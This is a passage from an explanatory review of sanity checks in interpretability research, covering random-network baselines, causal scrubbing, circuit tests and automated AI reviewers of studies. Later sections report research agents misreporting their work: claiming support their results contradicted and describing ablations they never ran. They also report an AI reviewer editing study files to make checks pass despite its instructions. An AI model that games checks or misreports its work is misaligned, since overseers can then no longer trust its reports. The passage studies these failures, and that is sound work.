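| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
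| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the third column, guessing scores 0.5. On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Full training helps SAEs, but by surprisingly little on the metrics that are supposed to show that features are meaningful. The paper's significance tests, on three SAE training runs per version, favoured the fully trained SAEs over the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each metric and no single baseline does well on all of them.

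The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). That permits

**d** = 0.8 **r** + 0.6 **u**

where **r** is the random starting direction and **u** is any direction at right angles to it. The SAE can choose **u** freely, so a feature can have a similarity of 0.6 with whatever it needs to represent. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given true direction, but 0.6 may be enough to be useful. Their best answer to this objection is an experiment with a limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681, and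 the concept score to 0.637.

The editing score is also hard to interpret, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended attribute (the country Paris is in, say) and how often it leaves other attributes alone (the language people speak there). An edit that does nothing always fails the first test and always passes the second. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE had an explained variance of 0.000 and still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The close match in that model is therefore weak evidence about random features, because even the trained SAE hardly edits anything. In Gemma's layer 12, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is also only slightly above 0.5, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.728.

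Korznikov and colleagues anticipated the objection that SAE features may be meaningful as groups even if single features aren't, so they gave the concept detector five features instead of one. At layer 12, the fully trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best baseline scored 0.797, a wider gap than with one feature. They consider the gap small and point out that people label and manipulate SAE features one at a time. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

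These baselines arrived more than two years after the first SAE papers. The idea resembles Roger's use of untrained probes to check contrast-consistent search, but an SAE has more parts, so the researchers had to decide which to freeze and how firmly. They also had to choose how to draw the random numbers. Drawing the frozen decoder's directions to follow the overall spread of real activations raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570, but doing the same for the frozen encoder lowered it from 0.475 to 0.112. An automated check that used only one way of drawing random numbers could easily have made a baseline too weak. The paper now recommends a fixed procedure, including multiple training runs where feasible, and advises against reducing the results to a single pass or fail.

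### Distributed alignment search

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a single direction, but Geiger and colleagues invented it to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their examples is a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "She is holding a dog" implies "She is holding an animal", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. The proposed algorithm has two variables, whether there is a negation and how the key words are related. DAS looks for a rotation of BERT's activations after which one block of numbers represents the negation and another the word relation. To test a rotation, it runs the network on two inputs, copies the negation block from one run into the other, and checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is the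 *interchange intervention accuracy*. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights.

A search over rotations might succeed by luck if the space is large enough. According to the blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, Geiger and colleagues tested this on a small network that judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal. With random weights, accuracy was near chance (0.5) for small hidden layers but rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. They did not run the check on BERT, the model used for their best-known result.

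The blogger ran it in 2026. The method had been in use since at least 2023, so the check took about three years to get from one experiment to the other. In the replication on the trained BERT, the best of three runs reached 0.952, close to the original 1.00. With fully random weights, the search never exceeded 0.393. The blogger also borrowed the cascading test from Adebayo and colleagues, which randomizes the network from the top down:

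| Randomized parts | BERT's score on the task (F1) | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Output classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Also layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Also layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Also layer 9, where DAS intervenes | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The post counts both tests as passed because accuracy falls as more of the network becomes random, but the results can be read less favourably. A classifier that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-way task gets an F1 score of 0.333, averaged over both answers. If the fully random BERT does this, copying activations into it probably can't change its answer much, so the search had little chance of succeeding whether or not DAS is prone to false alarms. The rows for layers 10 and 11 are more worrying, because the network no longer does the task at all, yet DAS reaches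 about 0.7 for an algorithm that is supposed to explain how it does the task. The lower layers are still trained and may well represent both variables, so this score isn't simply an error. But a reviewer who saw 0.7 for another network should not take it as good evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

The blogger's last test took more thought because it needed wrong algorithms to compare with the right one. Accuracy on the trained BERT was 0.507 with shuffled target answers and 0.503 with two meaningless random variables, so the rotation can't fit just any algorithm. As the blogger acknowledges, though, these algorithms were obviously wrong, and a plausible but wrong one would be a harder test.

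### Why the map needs restrictions

DAS allows only rotations, but the general theory behind it, *causal abstraction*, allows other ways of matching activations to an algorithm's variables. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

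The problem is clearest when the map can be any function. Suppose a random network produces a different activation for every pair of sentences. The map could then be a lookup table that identifies the sentences from the activation and records whether they contain "not" and how their key words are related. When a researcher swaps the negation, the table can return whichever activation makes the later layers give the expected answer. The table alone makes the algorithm appear to fit the random network perfectly.

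A rotation has much less freedom, because it must treat every input the same way and preserve all distances between activations. This probably explains why DAS fails on a random BERT, though the 0.64 in the wide network suggests that even a rotation can produce accidental matches if the network is wide enough. The blogger's results therefore don't apply to a more flexible map. Anyone who uses one would have to repeat the random-network check with that map and decide how much flexibility is reasonable.

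### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats all these cases as one statistical problem and proposes a standard test against random networks. The test works as follows:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and compute a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomize the network *B* times, and apply the same method to each random version.
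3. Count how many random versions score at least as high as *T*, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random versions scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

The paper tries this with 20 random networks per experiment. The smallest possible *p* is then 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. Probes for film-review sentiment did much better than chance at every layer of BERT, but no layer passed the new test. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places beat the random networks by the final layers. The sentiment failures show that beating chance was weak evidence that BERT had learned sentiment. BERT may still have information about it, since a single lucky random network is enough to make a layer fail.

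This test still requires choosing how much of the network to randomize. For sentiment, the researchers randomized the whole network. For places, they kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some information about location, to test whether the later layers add to it. The paper credits the basic comparison to probing studies from as early as 2018, about seven years before this general procedure.

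The paper calls the removal of such false discoveries "a very low bar" and considers the deeper problem to be that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. It therefore asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the smallest average error:

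*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* predicts)

If two explanations are tied for the smallest error, researchers can't distinguish them from the data and should report that uncertainty instead of picking one. For example, suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either alone is enough to produce the right answer. If researchers test only whether a pathway can produce the answer by itself, "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" do equally well. Switching A off rules out the claim that only A matters, because the network still gets the answer right.

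The paper presents this framework as tentative, and researchers must still choose the questions and the alternative explanations. Random networks are the easy case because a script can generate as many as it needs. Somebody had to think of layout before a script could generate Devbunova's alternative, that probes for evaluation awareness respond to the layout of test questions.

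## Which tests a pipeline could have run at the time

Suppose that, the day before each decisive test came out, an automated pipeline had run every published check on the claim in question. In some cases it would have run the decisive test itself, in others something similar, and in others nothing relevant. The table sorts the cases by which of these would have happened. The precedent is the closest earlier procedure, and the delay is the time from the claim to the test.

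| Claim | Decisive test | Earliest precedent | What someone had to choose | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation maps explain a classifier's decisions | Randomize the weights and compare maps (2018) | Permutation tests, 1930s | What to scramble and what should then change | About 4 years | New |
| Accurate probes show what ELMo encodes | Random labels that stay with each word (2019) | Shuffled labels for whole networks, 2017 | That a word keeps its label | 1 to 2 years | Adapted |
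| A BERT neuron has one meaning | Other text collections (2021) | Testing on fresh data, long standard | Which collections | None (same team) | Adapted |
| A successful edit confirms where a fact is stored | Fact-by-fact comparison, with edits at other layers (2023) | Comparison of averages, 2022 | The unit of comparison | 11 months | New |
| A direction that changes the answer is one the model uses | Patching without the disconnected part (2023) | Patching the whole activation | How to split the direction | Under a year | New |
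| Truthfulness is localized in 16 attention heads | The best available edit at random heads (2025) | Edits at other locations, 2023 | How to find the best edit | Under 2 years | Adapted |
| Locating knowledge helps to remove it | Planting knowledge in known weights, then unlearning there and elsewhere (2025) | Edits at other locations, 2023 | Where and how to plant it | Varies by method | Adapted |
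| CCS does much better than guessing | Untrained probes (2023) | Untrained networks as a baseline for probes, 2018 | Almost nothing | 3 months | Routine |
| The CCS loss explains the accuracy of CCS | PCA on the same pairs (2023) | The original CCS paper, 2022 | Nothing | 5 months | Routine |
| CCS finds what a model knows | Distractor features (2023) | One suffix added to every text, 2023 | The distractor | 1 year | New |
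| High description scores show that SAE features reflect training | The same scores on randomized networks (2025) | The same control on a one-layer model, 2023 | Nothing, if one copies the 2023 procedure | Just over a year | Routine |
| High benchmark scores show that an SAE has learned meaningful features | SAEs with frozen random parts (2026) | Untrained probes, 2023 | Which parts to freeze, and how firmly | Over 2 years | Adapted |
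| DAS shows that BERT carries out a given algorithm | The same search on a random BERT (2026) | The same check on a small network | Nothing | About 3 years | Routine (the claim held up) |
| Probes detect that a model recognizes a test | Real requests rewritten as test questions (2026) | Distractor features, 2023 | Layout as the suspect | Varies by study | New |

The pipeline would have run the four routine tests immediately, instead of three months to three years later. But running them earlier would have helped less than this suggests, at least for CCS. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns (2022) wrote that it had been unclear whether anyone could beat chance without labels, so 50% seemed a natural baseline. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) asked that future studies report results for random probes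 instead. Comparing CCS with random probes or PCA could not have revealed that a probe was predicting Alice's opinion.

### When the default version gives the wrong answer

A pipeline would usually have run some version of the adapted tests, but often one that the claim would have passed. For example, a script that shuffled labels separately for every occurrence of a word would have missed the memorization that Hewitt and Liang's control exposed.

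The claim about 16 attention heads would have passed too, because editing them worked much better than making the same kind of edit at random heads. Editing all 1,024 heads made the model no more truthful than editing those 16, which also seemed to support the claim. But when Wang and Veitch trained an edit without restricting it to particular heads, it did far better than either, which suggested that the original kind of edit was poor. To compare locations fairly, they needed the best edit at each one.

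In each layer, a matrix *W* combines the outputs *o* of all the heads. Ordinary fine-tuning can change what comes out of *W*, but nobody can attribute that change to particular heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained changes of the form

addition to the layer's output = (*a*·*o*) *Wb*

The vector *b* passes through *W* just as the heads' outputs do, so each head has its own block of numbers in *b*. Setting every block to zero except those of the chosen heads limits the edit to those heads. The number *a*·*o* sets the edit's strength for each input. The training objective, which makes truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones, came from existing work on alignment. A pipeline could have had all these parts in 2023 and still had no reason to combine them.

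A poor edit can also make a location seem less suitable for editing than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines how to install new behaviour in attention heads, whereas most editing work targets MLPs. Changing only the content that a head passes on has a weak effect, because the head averages over several positions in the text. The edit succeeds if it also changes where the head attends, at a strength suited to the head's normal range. A single fixed strength is far too small for some heads and saturates others, so a script that uses one default strength could easily produce the false result that attention can't hold the new behaviour.

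A pipeline can make up for some of this by brute force. It could try ten text collections, or freeze each part of an SAE in turn, and report the full range of results. This works when there is a short list of options to try. It is less promising for finding the best edit, or for recognizing that layout might explain a result.

### Causal scrubbing

Deriving the test from the claim itself would be better still. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a way to do this in December 2022. A researcher writes down an explanation as a diagram of simple calculations and specifies which part of the model performs each one. An algorithm then determines which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, swaps them all, and measures how much worse the model performs.

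For example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D says yes if either check succeeds. Another part, C, and the third number are irrelevant. The test goes as follows (the particular inputs are illustrative):

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The explanation says that D's value is "yes".
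2. Pick a random input for which D should have the same value, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A should say yes and B should say no.
3. Compute A on a random input whose first number is above 3, and B on one whose second number is not. Randomly replace the numbers that each part supposedly ignores.
4. Take C's activation from any input at all.
5. Feed these activations into D, let the model finish, and score its output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).
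6. Repeat this many times and average the loss.

If the explanation is right, the swaps should make no difference on average. The result is usually given as

share recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after swaps) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss)

Redwood Research replaces a part's activations with real activations instead of zeros because the claim being tested is that the part carries no relevant information, not that the model could do without it. Zeros might also put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

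In a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced, a rough explanation naming three important attention heads recovered 93% of the loss. Adding detailed claims about what those heads compute reduced this to 72%. At 72%, the model's loss after the swaps was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it would have had by always giving the same probability. The percentage still looks high because it is measured against the loss on shuffled labels, which is very large for a very confident model.

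In the other application, the researchers tested a simple, popular explanation of *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The explanation recovered only 35%, but this rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along several more paths. The procedure found a fault in a well-regarded explanation without anyone having to guess the fault in advance, though people still had to work out what was missing.

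A low score is therefore informative, but a high score is much weaker evidence. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on artificial calculations with known answers. When the true calculation added four digits in a certain order, explanations with the wrong order generally did worse the more they got wrong. But some false explanations passed. In one example, the model adds up a list but mistakenly adds 2 to the total, and the last item in each list is either 1 or −1. The false explanation is that the model ignores this last item, so the algorithm replaces it at random. Half the time nothing changes and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases, 1 becomes −1 and the error disappears. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error grows to 4:

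average error = ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

This is the same as before the swaps, so the false explanation recovers 100%. Checking each input separately would have exposed it.

Correlated features are a harder problem. If two properties always occur together in the data, the algorithm makes the same swaps for both, so its results don't show which one the model uses. For the usual evaluation-awareness probes, an explanation based on the text's purpose would therefore pass as easily as one based on its layout. Someone would still have to suspect layout and build new data in which it varies separately from purpose.

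Someone also has to supply the explanation to be tested. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of causal abstraction, a related approach, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing, although it has had some success on toy models. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later wrote in a review that it is moderately annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad, which gives people little incentive to use it. He thinks the explanations really are unimpressive, and Redwood Research gave up interpretability work a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results. With a pipeline, at least the annoyance of implementing the method would no longer be a reason to avoid it.

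### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for a narrower kind of claim. A *circuit* is a set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that supposedly performs a particular task. To run a circuit alone, a researcher replaces what arrives along all other connections, for instance with activations from a slightly altered prompt. Three of the tests are strict:

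- *Equivalence*: the circuit alone should outscore the full model about as often as the full model outscores it. Shi and colleagues allow anything between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its connections. A circuit fails if one of its own connections clearly doesn't beat 90% of these.

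Two artificial circuits, compiled from known programs, passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models passed equivalence. The circuit for induction passed the other two tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit that works out whether John gave the milk to Mary failed all three, as did one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. About half of the connections in this last circuit could be removed without making it a worse match for the model.

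The strict tests may be too strict. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model but not by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The circuits for names and years matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary.

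Conversely, a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test whenever the test finds no difference, which can easily happen when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The results also depended on the method of removal. When activations from altered prompts replaced the original ones, removing only the circuit for names or the one for years did more damage than removing everything. This strange result disappeared with zeros instead. These tests are adapted checks because, although a script can run them all, someone has to choose the altered prompts, the score and the size of the random circuits.

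### A correct location and a wrong inference

Neither approach would have caught the error about editing facts. Causal scrubbing was published a month before the paper by Hase and colleagues, so the imagined pipeline would have had access to it. If causal scrubbing had confirmed that the MLPs at layer 17 carry the location of the Space Needle, that would have been a correct statement about what happens when the model runs, and successful edits at layer 6 would not contradict it. The mistake was to infer that the layer carrying a fact is the place to edit it, and that inference was not part of the diagram being tested.

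Hase and colleagues list three questions that a successful edit leaves open: whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether editing the localized place is necessary, and whether it is the best place to edit. A pipeline with a list of locations and an editing method can test all three today. In 2022 nobody had instructed a pipeline to run these tests, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work that focused on the connection between localization and editing or showed that edits worked better elsewhere.

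### Objections to the sorting

The verdicts depend on how broadly one describes the earlier tests. If "try a baseline" counts as a published check, nothing in the table is new, but a description that broad doesn't tell a script what to do. A more reasonable standard is that two people given only the description and the claim should build nearly the same test. "Score an untrained probe" meets this standard, but "add an irrelevant feature" does not, because one person might change the tense and another might add a professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues got very different results with those two changes.

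Some verdicts remain debatable. Statisticians have warned since at least 1950 that a relation between averages may not hold for individual cases. If this warning counts as a template, a pipeline would have asked Meng and colleagues for fact-by-fact figures, and that test was adapted rather than new. Randomizing the weights could similarly count as an adapted permutation test, and rewriting requests as an adapted distractor test. This would leave eight adapted tests and only two new ones, the test for disconnected directions and the original distractor test. So the adapted group may well be the largest. The routine verdicts are more secure, because in each case researchers had already used nearly the same procedure on a similar claim.

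Another objection is that a new test looks obvious once someone has invented it. CCS is a useful case because the discussion happened in public. In December 2022, Burns was worried that the method might find "what a human would say" instead of the model's own beliefs. In March 2023, Roger added suffixes such as "That's right!" to the texts to find out whether CCS still worked when the answer wasn't the last thing in the text. CCS did much worse on the last layer of GPT-J, while a probe trained with labels did not. Using two different suffixes and assigning them at random, which is essentially the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, seems a tiny step from Roger's test, but it tests a different suspicion. The random version took another nine months, and Farquhar and colleagues say their theorems motivated it. A pipeline that held only published tests would not have had the random version, and one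 that also read about Burns's worry would still have had to turn that worry into an experiment.

Hindsight can also make a test look less original. Finding a precedent is much easier once you know what the test is, so some of the adapted tests may have seemed quite original at the time.

The selection of cases is a more serious problem. Except for the claim about BERT's algorithm, every claim is in the table because somebody found a fault in it or in the evidence for it. Undiscovered errors are missing, and they probably require new tests more often than the errors in the table, since routine checks are easier to run. This is only a tendency, because researchers took three years to run a simple check on BERT. Still, the four routine tests out of fourteen can't be used to estimate the share of errors a pipeline would catch.

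Whether a pipeline could have run a test also depends on the date. Farquhar and colleagues adopted random probes as their lower baseline within nine months of Roger's proposal, and a script can now randomize weights or compare tracing and editing fact by fact without anyone having to think of the test. But publication doesn't make every new test routine. The distractor test, for example, is now an adapted check, because someone still has to choose the distractor. Devbunova's test may become routine, since a script can prompt a language model to rewrite ordinary requests in the same benchmark format for every new probe of evaluation awareness.

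## Automated reviewers of interpretability research in 2026

Researchers were building such pipelines by 2025. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an *automated reviewer*, which is an AI system that examines a study's text, code and results and reports faults. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and repeats experiments as well as reading about them.

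### What MechEvalAgent checks

For each study, the reviewer receives a plan (goal, hypothesis and method), the code and data, a walkthrough of how to run the code, and the final report. If a *research agent* (an AI system that designs, runs and writes up experiments) did the work, the reviewer also sees the instructions a person gave it. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted the goals, claims and methods from the researchers' papers.

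Several specialized agents then work through 23 yes-or-no items:

| Dimension | What the items require |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results, and the code carries out the plan. Effects are not negligible next to the baseline. The report justifies key choices and conclusions, and gives error bars or significance tests. A research agent's plan follows its instructions. |
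| Reproducibility | Each block of code runs, computes what it should, serves the goal and repeats nothing. Someone else can restore the software and repeat the study without guessing. The repetition gives stable results within 5% of the original, the same conclusions and no new information. |
| Generalizability | The finding holds for at least one example in a new model and one in new data. A new method works on at least one similar task. |

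MechEvalAgent repeats a study by giving a fresh session of the same model the plan and the code, but not the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the new results with the original ones. MechEvalAgent does all of this three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 studies. A research agent carried out 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories by human researchers, including the one for ROME.

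### What it found

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. None of the research agent's 20 studies passed the item on error bars and significance tests, while six of the ten human studies did.

In one case, a research agent replicated work on the GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the milk to". When the agent ran its proposed circuit alone, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, meaning that it slightly preferred the wrong one. The agent still wrote in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. MechEvalAgent quoted the figure and failed the study on four of the five consistency items, while the human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient. Bai and colleagues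 suspect that the research agent remembered the published circuit and wrote the conclusion it expected to reach.

Other faults only came to light because the reviewer ran or read the code:

- In a study of how models complete acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.
- A human repository on erasing concepts from models had no code for two of the experiments in the paper, a probing analysis and a test of robustness to attacks.
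- A study of unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing a random one.

In the last case, the research agent ran a random baseline and then ignored the result. MechEvalAgent detected the contradiction, but its checklist did not require a random baseline.

Tan, a co-author, gives another example in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which a research agent's "validation" ran no experiments and only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started from.

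### How much the agreement is worth

Three human experts applied the same checklist to the same studies and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items. The experts found 87 faults, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 faults the experts had missed, mostly in reproducibility. The experts took 2.2 hours per study on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for the research agent's studies and about an hour for human repositories.

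The 20 faults that only humans found mostly involved interpretation and scope. For example, the report on a study of multilingual instructions presented a neuron's support value of +0.13 as if it applied to the whole task, but the value came from translation alone.

The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most items passed. MechEvalAgent's average pass rate was between 75% and 79% in each group of studies, and the humans found fewer faults than it did. A reviewer that passed every item would therefore probably have agreed with the humans about 80% of the time too. The 67 faults that both MechEvalAgent and the humans found are better evidence, because such a reviewer would have found none of them.

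Bai and colleagues also tried two restricted versions, one that saw only the report and one that saw the code but couldn't run it. Agreement fell to about 45% on average. This supports their case for running the code, but part of the drop was almost inevitable. Both versions marked too many items as failed, and a reviewer that can't run code has little basis for passing an item that says the code runs.

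The human reviews are a weak benchmark. All three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one reviewed each study, so the rate of agreement between experts is unknown. They rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension, but reading a specific explanation of a fault may have inclined them to accept it. Some of the 51 extra faults may also come from the strict rule that one failure in three runs counts as a fault. When Bai and colleagues required two failures instead, agreement rose to 89.4%.

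The reviewer was also biased toward passing work and tended to use ambiguity in an item to justify a pass. In early runs, it sometimes modified a study's files to make an item pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files. It also sometimes silently changed code that it was supposed to copy and rerun exactly.

Tan says the team does not know how to evaluate an evaluator like this one. One possibility is to plant known errors in sound studies and count how many the evaluator finds.

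### What the checklist leaves out

No item requires a random-weights control or a distractor test. The closest is the item on effect size, which mentions "baseline behavior". A thorough reviewer might take that to include a network with random weights, but two reviewers with only this wording would be unlikely to build the same test. A 2023 paper on contrast-consistent search could have passed all the items on generalizability, because the method worked on several models and datasets before anyone tested it by adding the distractor word "Banana" to the reviews in a dataset.

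The checklist item on new data might have exposed the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to questions about songs. But one successful example is enough to pass this item, and the checklist doesn't specify how different the new data must be. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing these items does not guarantee that a result transfers. In some cases MechEvalAgent checked only whether the general role of the early layers carried over to another model, which the human experts considered insufficient.

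The item most likely to have led from the ROME repository to the finding that tracing doesn't show where to edit is the one that requires a justification for every important conclusion. But Meng and colleagues had given a justification, which was that tracing and editing peaked in the same layers on average. To reject it, a reviewer would already have to suspect that the two did not match for individual facts. The items on new models and new data would not have helped much either, because ROME also works on GPT-J and on facts that tracing locates elsewhere. Another item requires tests to confirm that each component has the function described in the plan, but Bai and colleagues did not apply that part of the checklist to human repositories.

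Bai and colleagues report pass rates for the ten human repositories together, with no separate result for ROME. All failures on generalizability came from this group, so ROME may have failed a generalizability check, but a failure would not show that MechEvalAgent had questioned the link between locating and editing.

Some items even discourage a reviewer from doing more than repeating the original work. They require the repetition to reach the same conclusions as the original and contain no new information. These requirements are meant to catch invented results, but taken literally, they would fail a repetition that added a random-weights control and reported the outcome.

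Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that MechEvalAgent can find more faults without the checklist, because it explores more of the study. They describe this as anecdotal and don't say what the extra faults were. The checklist does little harm if they were more broken scripts, but it may be suppressing the most valuable part of the review if they included new ways for a conclusion to be wrong.

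### Guidelines that would have caught more

Several of the missing tests appear in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a position paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026). They recommend running every method on null baselines, such as random models and scrambled labels, and checking that the results get worse. An explanation that survives when the weights or labels are random "fails a minimum bar". They also suggest training sparse autoencoders several times to see whether the same features return, and comparing automated feature descriptions with those for random models.

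One of their criteria is that changes inside the proposed circuit should reproduce the effect and changes outside it should not. This is close to the test that ROME's account of storage failed. A reviewer who counts an edit as a change and the traced layers as the circuit would next edit other layers, where ROME works just as well. The reviewer would still have to decide whether to compare averages or individual facts. The guideline came three years after Hase and colleagues published their result, so it is not evidence that a 2022 checklist would have included this criterion.

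Lan and colleagues don't want anyone to treat such guidelines as a definitive test, and they warn of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist". An invented medical example shows how a study can pass most of an audit and still be wrong. Researchers use activation patching to find the components that make a model flag heart attacks as urgent. The auditors find the prompts and baselines sound and reproduce the main results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". They recompute the effects as

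score("urgent") − score("not urgent")

where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. Several components that had seemed important now have no effect or a negative one, so the central claim fails.

Their own automated tool is much simpler than MechEvalAgent. A language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on ten points, including null baselines. A toy explanation of the circuit for John and Mary passed eight. It lacked evidence that the circuit was stable across training runs and that the researchers had explored ties when deciding which parts to remove.

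The tool is given only the text, like the version of MechEvalAgent that had no access to code, so a report could pass even if it described a control nobody ran. The blog post *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes research agents that claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code did neither.

### When the agent already knows the answer

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found several problems with judging research agents by how well they replicate published findings. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuit tasks from the literature. They gave the agent the components of each circuit, and it had to work out what they did. It ran experiments on each component, with about 14 tool calls on average, and wrote a description. Claude then grouped components with similar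 functions, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments, did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the circuit for John and Mary without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. Claude's memorization would have been easy to miss, since it had never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes.

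To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed noise into the results of its experiments:

result shown = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

An agent that only recited the paper would be equally accurate at any noise level *α*. Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but dropped substantially once *α* exceeded 0.7, so it depended at least partly on the experiments. The resistance to moderate noise is harder to interpret, because it could come from memory or from an ability to read noisy data.

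The published answers can also be wrong. One paper described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word fragment, but in 150 ordinary texts, that fragment received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the published label would lose points.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it passes on (OV). Each time they measure the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero if the predictions stay the same:

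distance between two heads = ½ (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

A *silhouette score* then shows whether heads are closer to others in their own group than to heads in the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups, average | Agent's groups, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
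| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The random groups serve as a null baseline, and the agent's groups beat them on every task. But the test covers only the grouping, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would get full marks. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

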